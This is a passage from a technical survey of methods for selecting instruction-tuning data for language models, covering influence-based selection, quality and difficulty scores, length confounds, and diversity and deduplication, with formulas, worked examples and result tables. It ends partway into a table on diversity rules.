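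The evidence from newer models is less favourable. *TRACE* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same four source datasets and three benchmarks, and selected 5% of the data. With Qwen 2.5 7B, LESS averaged 70.0, random selection 69.8 and the model without fine-tuning 69.7. With Llama 3.1 8B, LESS averaged 65.1 and random selection 65.2, both below the untuned model's 66.0. LESS clearly beat random selection only with OLMo 7B, by 33.5 to 28.8. For the Llama and OLMo models, *TRACE* took the LESS scores from another team's paper but ran its own random baseline, so small differences there mean little. Even so, neither of the two stronger models shows the three-point average gain that LESS had with Llama 2 7B.

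### Duplicates and the gap between loss and accuracy

LESS scores each example independently of the others, so it counts a duplicate as a second improvement of the same size. Xia and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but say that methods that model interactions between examples require too much computation for language models.

Zhao and colleagues offer a relatively cheap remedy, a penalty for choosing examples whose gradients resemble those already selected. Their method, QSGS, builds the subset one example at a time, each time adding the candidate with the highest value of

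$$\text{Rel}(z) - 2\lambda \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{S}} w(z, z')$$

where $\text{Rel}(z)$ is the candidate's total influence on the queries and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving aside the learning-rate weights, $w$ is one plus the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Suppose we have selected an example with a relevance of 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. An exact copy has $w = 2$ and is now worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. An example with a relevance of 0.7 and an unrelated gradient has $w = 1$ and is worth 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it goes in next.

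This matters most when the budget is small. Zhao and colleagues used QSGS to select 1,350 of 270,000 examples (0.5%) and report better results than LESS on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. QSGS also generates new examples for parts of the target that the subset misses, but most of the gain came from the selection rule.

Lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy, which is a deeper problem because LESS selects data specifically to lower the query loss. Xia and colleagues saw this in their own runs. The loss averages over every token of a long worked solution, while the grader may check only the final number. A model can get better at predicting phrases like "she has … left" and still get the arithmetic wrong. Averaging also hides differences between tokens in a long response's gradient, since some may help with the target and others may not. Selecting individual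 tokens would address this, but Xia and colleagues considered the computation infeasible.

### Balancing several skills

LESS selects data for one target at a time, but most developers want a model with several skills. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, tried LESS with seven benchmarks at once, covering code, mathematics, logic, knowledge and instruction following. They trained Llama 3 8B on subsets of UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. LESS scored half a point higher than random selection with 5% of the data, and half a point lower with 10% and 15%.

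Influence scores for different tasks are on different scales. Average influence scores were much higher for MMLU than for BBH, although the pool contained reasoning problems and little that resembled MMLU. Because LESS keeps each candidate's highest score on any task, it selected far too many examples for MMLU. This didn't improve results even on MMLU, where, with 10% of the data, LESS scored 64.7 and random selection scored 64.9.

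Answer length may be part of the cause. For six of the seven tasks, average influence was higher when the answers in the query set were shorter (a correlation of −0.77). This suggests that cosine similarity doesn't entirely remove the length problem. But the pattern did not hold between individual queries within a task, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Dai and colleagues propose BIDS, which corrects the scores in two steps. First, it puts all queries on the same scale. If $A_{ij}$ is the influence of candidate $i$ on query $j$, BIDS subtracts the mean score for that query and divides by the standard deviation:

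$$A_{ij}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Then it selects examples one at a time. For each remaining candidate, it compares the normalised scores with the average scores of the examples selected so far, and takes the candidate with the largest advantage on any query. Suppose there is one coding query and one mathematics query:

| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
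| Candidate 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

BIDS picks candidate 1 first. Candidate 2 then scores no higher than the selected average on either query, while candidate 3 scores 1.4 higher on mathematics, so BIDS picks candidate 3 next. Taking the highest scores would have picked candidates 1 and 2. But the rule only weakly guards against duplicates. With candidates 1 and 3 selected, the average coding score falls to 1.1, so BIDS would next pick an exact copy of candidate 1 if there were one.

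| Average of seven benchmarks, Llama 3 8B | 5% of pool | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LESS | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

BIDS had the best average at every budget, but much of its lead over random selection comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions. With 15% of the pool, BIDS scored 22.6 on IFEval and random selection scored 18.8. On the other six benchmarks taken together, BIDS was slightly behind random selection.

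Selecting the highest-scoring examples can work worse than random selection, even with a single target. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) mixed 5,000 training problems from GSM8K with 5,000 general instructions from the Dolly dataset, then used LESS scores to select 1,000 examples for GSM8K. Every selected example was a GSM8K problem, and nearly all were of similar length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.3% after training on them, compared with 38.9% after training on a random 1,000. When they used the same scores but required equal numbers from the two datasets and from four length groups within each, the model scored 55.3%.

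Replacing half the mathematics problems with general instructions improved the mathematics score by a surprisingly large amount. All of these scores are low for this model, which Su and colleagues attribute to the chat format used in training and a strict test that allowed only 256 tokens per answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from producing answers that the test could read. Training again on an identical subset also changed the score by as much as 8.9 points. It is well established that the selection was narrow, since this appeared in all three of their samples, but how much this lowered the score is less certain.

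### The cost of gradients, and cheaper substitutes

Xia and colleagues needed 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor to compute the gradients for their 270,000 pairs at four checkpoints. The stored vectors took up 17.7 gigabytes, and scoring the pool for a new target then took less than a minute. The time needed to compute gradients grows in proportion to the pool, so 5.8 million pairs would take about 1,000 hours. Using one checkpoint instead of four cut the computing time to a quarter but lost about half of the gain over random selection.

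The scores also go out of date as the model changes. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a method that recomputes them periodically, for example after every epoch, because early scores become worse at predicting how much an example will reduce the loss. Su and colleagues found that most of this recomputation is unnecessary. Candidate gradients from 40 training steps earlier gave almost the same overall ranking as new ones, but the top tenth was missing 10 to 22% of the right examples. Recomputing only the 30% of candidates with the highest old scores recovered the exact top tenth in all seven of their settings and made each repeat selection 3.4 times faster. Approx-LESS, which Tian and colleagues summarise, instead saves time by training a regression model to predict the scores.

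LESSER makes a more drastic cut. A gradient normally requires a forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, and then a backward pass through all its layers. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, use only the gradient of the output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. That gradient follows directly from quantities already available after the forward pass:

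$$g(z) = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state used to predict response token $y_t$, $p_t$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to every token in the vocabulary, and $e_{y_t}$ is a list of zeros with a one at the correct token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, predicted probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first token correct, the difference $p_t - e_{y_t}$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the model had given the first token a probability close to 1, the difference would have been close to zero. LESSER weights the hidden states by these errors, so tokens that the model already predicts well barely count. RDS+ also uses the final hidden states, but it weights them by position.

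A random projection again shortens the result to 8,192 numbers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that LESSER takes 3.2 hours on an A100 for a pool of 197,196 pairs, compared with 56.2 hours for LESS. LESSER also needs no warm-up.

They compared the methods on four models and five tasks: TyDiQA, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, HumanEval and BBH. For most of the scores of the other methods, they reused the runs of Nayak and colleagues. All the targeted methods selected by round-robin. These are the averages over the five tasks with 10,000 training examples:

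| Model | Random | RDS+ | LESS | LESSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.4 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 63.4 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 64.7 |

LESS averaged about one point above random selection on every model. LESSER did about as well on two of them, but on Qwen3 it was no better than random selection. The differences on individual tasks were larger. On TyDiQA, both gradient methods beat random selection with every model and budget, by as much as 12.7 points for LESS with 1,000 examples, while RDS+ usually did worse than random. On GSM8K, RDS+ beat both gradient methods on every model except Qwen3 when the budget was 5,000 or 10,000. A developer choosing between these methods would need to know which kind of task theirs resembles, and five benchmarks are too few to show what separates the two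 kinds.

LESSER and LESS choose mostly different examples. When each method selected 5,000 examples for Llama 2 7B, they had between 214 and 505 in common, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the full gradients of whole training batches, after subtracting the average gradient of random batches. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, two batches from the same LESS selection typically scored 0.53, a LESSER batch and a LESS batch scored 0.29, and an RDS+ batch and a LESS batch scored 0.03. Two subsets with few examples in common can therefore push the model in partly the same direction, which would explain how LESSER gets results similar to those of LESS with a much rougher score for each example.

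## The case for high-quality or difficult examples, and what the scores measure

Without a query set, a developer can still score each pair individually and keep the highest-scoring ones. Many pools contain wrong, vague or trivial responses that would make poor training data for any purpose.

LIMA argued in 2023 that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format in which to answer. If so, a thousand good demonstrations should be enough. Its dataset consists of 750 prompt-response pairs from online forums and similar sites, plus 250 that the researchers wrote themselves. On this view, poor examples do harm because the model learns to imitate them. The argument for difficult examples is that a model has little left to learn from a response it already predicts well.

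### Ratings and learned scorers

The simplest way to find good pairs is to have a strong language model grade them. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 pairs whose responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 pairs that scored at least 4.5. Training LLaMA 7B on these pairs took 14 minutes instead of 80, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers above those of a model trained on the full set. Three people also compared the 13B versions on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

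Benchmark scores changed much less. The filtered 7B model gained less than a point on each of three benchmarks and lost two points on MMLU. The number of good examples still mattered, since models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the top-rated pairs did worse than the one trained on all 9,229.

ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, address this problem with DEITA, which trains its scorers on several versions of the same example. They took 2,000 Alpaca pairs and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it harder each time by adding constraints or reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions in a single prompt. A LLaMA 7B model trained on these scores can estimate the complexity of any instruction. A second scorer, trained the same way on responses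 that ChatGPT had repeatedly improved, estimates quality.

DEITA multiplies each pair's complexity and quality scores. A pair with complexity 4 and quality 5 gets 20, so it ranks above a pair with complexity 6 and quality 3, which gets 18. The method then goes down the ranking, skipping pairs too similar to those it has already selected.

The quality scorer is probably biased toward longer responses. The prompt for improving responses asks ChatGPT for more depth and detail, so the improved versions will usually be longer. A model trained to tell the versions apart could do quite well from length alone.

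### Difficulty from the model's own predictions

Other scores use the model's own predictions and need no grader. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $\text{PPL} = e^{\ell}$. A loss of 1.2 gives a perplexity of 3.3, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 3.3 equally likely tokens. Selecting the pairs with the highest perplexity should give the ones that are hardest for the model.

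But perplexity depends heavily on length. If the correct response is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100. If the same token appears in a response with 99 others, each with a probability of 50%, the perplexity is only 2.1. Short answers can therefore get extreme scores that long answers almost never reach.

A response can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the instruction, such as unusual names or phrasing. Instruction-following difficulty, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Quantity to Quality*, tries to remove this effect by dividing by the loss on the response alone:

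$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\ell(y \mid x)}{\ell(y)}$$

If two responses each have a loss of 2.0 without their instructions, and adding the instructions lowers the losses to 1.2 and 1.8, their IFDs are 1.2/2.0 = 0.6 and 1.8/2.0 = 0.9. The second instruction helps the model less, so the second pair counts as harder. An IFD above 1 means that the instruction made the response less predictable. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that such pairs are mismatched and discard them, then select the remaining pairs with the highest scores.

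They first trained the model briefly on 1,000 examples to teach it the basics of following instructions, then computed the scores. LLaMA 7B trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the model trained on the full set by 49 to 26, with 25 ties, in a human comparison of 100 answers. With the top 10% of another dataset, WizardLM, the result was 37 to 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing examples by the loss given the instruction, without the division, produced a much worse model than training on the full set.

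Some later work, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), defines IFD as a ratio of perplexities rather than losses. The two versions agree on which pairs lie above 1 but can rank the rest differently. For example, the pair whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 is harder than one whose loss falls from 0.6 to 0.3 by the ratio of losses (0.6 against 0.5), but easier by the ratio of perplexities (0.45 against 0.74).

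IFD doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. Suppose an instruction cuts the loss on each of the first ten tokens of a response from 4 to 1. Each later token has a loss of 2 with or without the instruction, because the earlier part of the response already makes the topic clear. A ten-token response then has an IFD of 1/4, or 0.25, while a 200-token response has an IFD of 1.95/2.10, or 0.93. The instruction helps equally at the start of both responses, but the longer one gets a much higher difficulty score.

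The tasks that Li, Zhang and colleagues found at the two ends of the Alpaca ranking fit this explanation. In the top 5%, the most common requests were to write or generate a story. In the bottom 5%, they were to rewrite or edit a sentence. The researchers conclude that instructions with high IFD scores need creativity and deep understanding. Examples could also score high because their responses are long, and low because their responses mostly copy words from the instruction.

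Perplexity and IFD share another problem, which is that they compare the model with one reference response when many different ones might be good. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, ignore the reference when scoring. Their method, ADG, has the model answer each instruction five times with a setting that makes its output more random. It turns each answer into a vector of length 1 by averaging hidden states, then measures how the vectors are spread:

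$$D = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_K}, \qquad \text{score} = (1-\lambda) D + \lambda I$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the $K$ vectors, so $D$ is zero when all the answers coincide and rises as they move apart. Each $\gamma$ is the amount of spread along one direction, with the largest first, so $I$ is zero when all the variation lies along a single line. The best results came with $\lambda = 0.4$.

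Suppose half the answers have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Then $D$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 0, for a score of 0.3. If three answers have vectors at right angles to one another, $D$ is 0.67 and $I$ is 0.5, for a score of 0.6. ADG groups the instructions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and takes the highest-scoring ones from each.

The researchers selected 10,000 pairs from each of three pools and trained two models that had already been instruction-tuned. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, three pools and five runs.

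| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 45.6 | 62.2 |
| Random | 44.2 | 63.9 |
| IFD | 47.8 | 64.4 |
| ADG | 49.2 | 66.5 |

ADG did best with every model and pool, and IFD beat random selection in five of the six cases. However, ADG's advantage depends on its settings. With Llama 3 and one of the pools, ADG scored 50.9 and random selection scored 46.1. Using 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 lowered ADG's result to about 46, and using either half of the ADG score alone lowered it to below 44. A real measure of difficulty probably wouldn't be this sensitive to the number of clusters.

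### Length as a rival explanation

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several scores, including plain length, by using each to choose 6,000 pairs for training LLaMA 13B. They did this with a strong pool, built from the training data of leading open models, and with a weaker, more repetitive one. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Pairs chosen by | Strong pool | Weaker pool |
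|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest instruction | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Counting the words in the responses worked as well as the trained quality scorer in the weaker pool, but the scorer led by a quarter of a point in the strong pool. Perplexity did badly in both pools, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that it had chosen mostly very short responses. IFD also failed in the weaker pool but did well on the pools in the ADG experiments, so its usefulness seems to depend heavily on the pool.

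In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues selected examples by length alone, training Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers in 46% of comparisons with a model trained on LIMA, and the LIMA model's in 28%. The long-response model also beat one trained on the 1,000 pairs with the highest AlpaGasus ratings. The two subsets barely overlapped, and most of the longest responses had a rating of 3.5, far below the AlpaGasus threshold.

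Choosing the longest examples didn't always work best. For Llama 2 13B, LIMA was a better training set than the longest Alpaca examples. With a higher-quality pool, Evol-Instruct, the 1,000 top-rated pairs did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the 1,000 longest (a win rate of 4.3% against 4.1%), although the longest had a small advantage in direct comparisons. LIMA's responses are also more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones. Its curators may have picked long responses without meaning to, but length can't be all that matters, because LIMA did not win with the 7B model.

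*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) ran a similar test with Alpaca, WizardLM and the human-written Dolly dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on the longest responses again beat models trained on the responses ChatGPT rated highest. The margin (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) was 41 percentage points with 1,000 Alpaca pairs but only 6 points with WizardLM. Models trained on the shortest responses lost to models trained on the full pool by about 80 points.

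### Better answers, or a judge that likes long ones?

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model as judge, and such judges tend to give long answers higher scores. A model trained on long responses also writes long ones, so the comparisons could show only that training on long text produces text that GPT-4 scores highly.

One test is to make the competing models write answers of similar length. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues first prevented the rival models from stopping before 150 tokens. The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses, but this is weak evidence, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer will probably add padding. The researchers then used prompts to control the length, asking for a certain number of paragraphs or as few words as possible. In one comparison, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both preferred the model trained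 on long responses even though its answers were slightly shorter, averaging 184 tokens against 197 for the model trained on the full Alpaca set.

A second option is to use human judges. The same researchers collected 425 preferences from people told to ignore length, and 71% favoured the model trained on long responses over the full-pool model. Shen gave GPT-4 a similar instruction, and its verdicts matched the original ones 94% of the time. That could mean that length hadn't influenced the original verdicts, or that GPT-4 can't ignore length when asked to. Shen also read 50 of the comparisons that the model trained on long responses had won. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and the winning answer just had more detail, while in four the winning answer was worse.

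Quality can also be changed while length stays about the same. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses. Training on the new versions raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 3.2% to 6.0%. The model's answers became slightly shorter, so length does not explain the gain, although GPT-4's ratings may be biased towards GPT-3.5's writing style.

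The best reply to the charge of bias comes from tests that need no judge and reward no extra words. Shen trained Llama 2 7B on subsets of Alpaca and tested it on seven benchmarks with short or checkable answers:

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.7 | 11.5 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| Full Alpaca set | 44.0 | 7.0 | 36.8 | 46.2 |
| Random subset | 44.8 | 12.0 | 35.2 | 47.9 |
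| Top-rated responses | 44.8 | 13.0 | 35.7 | 48.1 |
| Longest responses | 45.7 | 14.5 | 41.3 | 49.9 |

Training on the longest responses gave the best average score, so the benefit can't come only from the judge's preferences. Part of it seems to come from avoiding the harm done by the other training sets, which lowered the base model's BBH score by three to four points. The longest responses raised that score by less than two points. Training on many short answers may make a model less likely to write out the reasoning steps BBH puzzles require.

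### More answer text for the same compute

Long responses might help for a simpler reason. The training loss covers only response tokens, so 1,000 long responses contain far more training signal than 1,000 ordinary ones. A fair test would compare subsets with equal amounts of text.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, came close to this. They examined four measures:

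- **Length:** the number of tokens in the instruction and response together.
- **Response ratio:** response tokens divided by instruction tokens.
- **Semantic density:** how rare the response's words are on average.
- **Alignment:** the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the instruction and the response.

For each measure, they sorted a dataset from low to high, cut it into three bins with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. With two models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), this took 48 runs. They judged each model by its perplexity on held-out data and by the scores Claude Sonnet 5 gave its answers.

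Response ratio was the most reliable guide. Models trained on the bin with the highest ratios consistently reached lower perplexity. When examples were binned by alignment, the middle bin did best on FLAN. Sonnet's scores separated the bins much less clearly, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Response ratio probably explains the odd result for alignment. In Natural Instructions, 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the top alignment bin, while in FLAN, 49% were in the middle one. To test this explanation, Necula and colleagues removed the examples with the highest response ratios from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again. With Qwen, the middle bin lost its advantage. When they instead removed the examples with the highest alignment and sorted by response ratio, the results hardly changed. This suggests that much of alignment's predictive power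 came from its association with response ratio.

The experiment equalised total tokens, which makes the amount of computation similar, but not response tokens. In FLAN, a typical example had a 44-token prompt and a response of about 25 tokens in the top bin, and a 114-token prompt and a three-token response in the other two. For the same total, the top bin therefore gave the model over ten times as much response text to learn from. This is a good practical reason to prefer such examples, but it doesn't make them better written or more accurate.

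These responses are also short compared with those in the Alpaca experiments. In Natural Instructions, the median response had nine tokens in the top bin and one in the other bins. The benefit may come mostly from replacing bare labels such as "positive" with full sentences. Each setting had a single run on a 10% sample of the data, so smaller differences between the measures could be due to chance.

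### When a better response is a worse lesson

People who choose training examples by quality rating assume that a model learns more from better responses. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had twenty models each answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers.

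Larger teachers often produced worse students. Responses from Gemma 2 9B worked better than those from Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. On a second set of instructions, GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judges gave its students lower scores for short answers. Length can't fully explain the gap, because it remained on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. GPT-4's student had a win rate of 6.6% there, compared with 19.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B's student.

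They also checked which scores would have predicted the ranking of teachers, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation with the students' results was 0.59 for response length, 0.43 for perplexity under the student's own base model, and 0.84 for IFD. Three reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer, had correlations of 0.57, 0.80 and 0.87. IFD and the best reward model did rather well, although Xu and colleagues describe the existing scores as inadequate. The spread among the reward models suggests that much depends on the choice of grader, which matters for AlpaGasus because its grader was a 2023 version of ChatGPT.

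Their own proposal lowers a teacher's reward if its responses are hard for the student to predict:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward, $L$ is the student's average loss on the responses before training, and $\beta$ is 3. A teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5 scores 4.0, while one with a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.7 scores 3.5. The correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.89, a small improvement for a formula with an adjustable constant. These figures describe whole datasets, so a score that ranks twenty teachers correctly may still rank individual examples poorly.

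### Step length in reasoning data

CAR counts a high loss against an example, the opposite of selection by perplexity or IFD. Some methods for choosing reasoning data go further and rank responses only by naturalness, the average probability the student model gives them. The idea is that a student model learns best from reasoning close to its own.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that these scores favour solutions with longer reasoning steps, meaning more tokens per step. They had four large reasoning models write five solutions apiece to each of 800 mathematics problems, 16,000 in all. Qwen3-4B-Base scored the solutions, and the researchers kept the five most natural of the 20 for each problem. The result held for all four scores they tried: average log probability, a version that uses only nearby steps, the average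 uncertainty (entropy) of the predictions, and perplexity, which ranks solutions in the same way as average log probability.

The first token of each step causes this. A solution can continue in many ways at that point ("But", "Wait", "So"), so the model gives each one a low probability. In one of the paper's examples, an eight-token step starts with a token whose log probability is −6.7, and the step averages −2.15. A 67-token step with the same opening words averages −0.41. If every first token has a log probability of −6 and every other token has −0.3, ten-token steps average −0.87 and 60-token steps average −0.40. The long steps score as more natural only because the first token counts for less in their average. Averaging has the opposite effect when a method selects for high perplexity, where it favors very short responses.

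Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One leaves the first token of each step out of the average. The other uses linear regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens affects the score, then removes that effect. Both reduced the difference in step length between selected and rejected solutions, and the second gave better results after training. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. For the last column, they chose the solutions with the lowest corrected scores as a check.

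| Model trained | Highest average log probability | Highest corrected score | Lowest corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.4 | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0 | 85.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 79.4 | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.5 | 81.6 | 79.6 |

The correction raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points. More than half of that gain remained when the researchers reversed the ranking and chose the least natural solutions, so most of the improvement came from no longer favouring long steps, and a smaller part came from naturalness itself. Wang and colleagues also report that selecting by the uncorrected scores drew too many solutions from a single source model. Since the four models write steps of different lengths, it's unclear how much of the damage came from long steps and how much from relying on one model. The comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't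 show whether choosing natural solutions works better than choosing at random.

Another method uses a score that grows with length by design. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, measure the model's uncertainty at every token of a solution and add up the values for the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens. They see these as the points where the reasoning could have gone several ways. A solution twice as long has twice as many tokens in that 0.5%, so its total tends to be larger.

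They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the highest-scoring 20% of a mathematics dataset and, for comparison, on equal-sized subsets chosen in other ways. The model trained on the highest-scoring examples averaged 31.3 on seven sets of competition problems, compared with 23.9 for random examples and 29.1 for the longest ones. Length alone thus accounts for about 5 of the roughly 7.5 points gained over random selection. When they averaged the uncertainty of the same tokens instead of summing it, which removes most of the effect of length, the result fell to 26.0.

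Long solutions may help here because hard problems need them. In another experiment, the researchers had a model write 32 solutions to each problem and chose only among the correct ones for that problem. This kept difficulty the same for every candidate. Choosing the two longest gave 28.8, about the same as choosing two at random (28.9), while choosing by summed uncertainty gave 30.1. With eight solutions per problem, the figures were 29.5, 29.3 and 30.1, in the same order. These results are consistent with length helping mainly by selecting harder problems, although the second experiment also used a different model and dataset.

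## The case for diversity and removing duplicates

The argument for diversity is that a selection rule should judge the subset as a whole. Quality and difficulty scores rate each example on its own, so a rule that takes the highest scores may select 500 excellent solutions to nearly identical percentage problems.

Write $f(\mathcal{S})$ for the value of a subset. Ranking examples by individual scores assumes that an example $z$ adds the same amount to any subset. The alternative is to assume diminishing returns:

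$$f(\mathcal{S} \cup \{z\}) - f(\mathcal{S}) \ \ge\ f(\mathcal{S}' \cup \{z\}) - f(\mathcal{S}') \qquad \text{whenever } \mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{S}'$$

The function $f$ is submodular, which means that adding an example $z$ to a subset raises $f$ at least as much as adding it later, once the subset has grown. If extra examples never lower $f$, a greedy rule that always adds the example with the largest gain reaches at least 63% of the highest value possible within the budget.

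Diversity can mean that the selected examples differ from one another, or that they represent every part of the pool, which researchers often call coverage. These goals can conflict, because a subset of the pool's strangest examples is very varied but covers the pool badly.

### From exact copies to whole subsets

The weakest form of diversity is having no exact copies. A hash function turns each text into a short code that is the same for identical texts, and the developer keeps one text per code. This method misses copies that differ by even a single comma.

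Near-duplicate removal compares the short word sequences in two texts. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences, their overlap is measured by the Jaccard similarity, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. Comparing every pair in a large pool would take too long, so developers often estimate the overlap with MinHash. MinHash applies a random hash function to every sequence in a text and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two texts have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches across 100 hash functions is a good estimate of it.

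A filter that removes texts with overlapping word sequences can still keep many short problems made from one template. For example, "A baker has 24 muffins" and "A baker has 30 muffins" share only one of their five distinct three-word sequences, an overlap of 0.2, so a filter that removes texts with an overlap above 0.8 would keep both.

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead of words. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), which deals with image data, describes the usual steps: divide the embeddings into clusters, compare all the pairs within each cluster, and group items whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The developer then keeps one item per group. Clustering greatly reduces the number of comparisons. A pool of 200,000 items has about 20 billion pairs, but dividing it into 1,000 equal clusters leaves only about 20 million to compare. The method misses duplicates that are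 in different clusters.

A developer can also check for duplicates while selecting. The method in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* goes down a ranking of candidates and adds $z$ only if

$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \cos\big(e(z), e(s)\big) < \tau$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $\tau$ the threshold. Suppose the budget is two, the threshold is 0.90, and there are three candidates:

| | Score | Similarity to A |
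|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – |
| B | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The rule takes A, skips B because 0.97 is above the threshold, and takes C. Ranking by score alone would have selected A and B. The rule accepts a much lower score to avoid a near-copy, which is worthwhile only if B repeats A. If A and B tell the same story but require different arithmetic, the rule has dropped a useful example.

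K-centre selection ignores scores and repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything selected so far:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}} \ \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} d(z, s)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. If 99 examples lie close together and one lies far away, k-centre selects the outlier by the second step, whether it shows a rare skill or is garbled text. Facility location, which the QDIT method uses, instead tries to minimise the total distance from every example in the pool to its nearest selected example. The outlier contributes only one of the 100 distances, so crowded regions have more influence on the selection.

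Other methods divide the pool into groups, for example by clustering embeddings or by having a language model assign labels, and sample from each group. According to *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), InsTag uses ChatGPT to produce 6,600 tags for user requests and selects complex examples with varied tags.

Finally, a developer can choose the set that compresses least. Programs such as gzip replace repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so a repetitive dataset shrinks more than a varied one. A greedy algorithm can build the set by adding, at each step, the examples that keep the compressed file largest relative to the original. This method considers the whole subset at once and needs no neural network, but it only detects repeated wording. Ten paraphrases of one problem would compress less than ten different algebra problems that all begin with the same sentence.

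Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared several of these rules without a quality filter, selecting 10,000 examples at a time from three merged chat datasets. The scores below combine MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results. They are measured in standard deviations from each model's average, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Selection rule | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
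|---|---|---|
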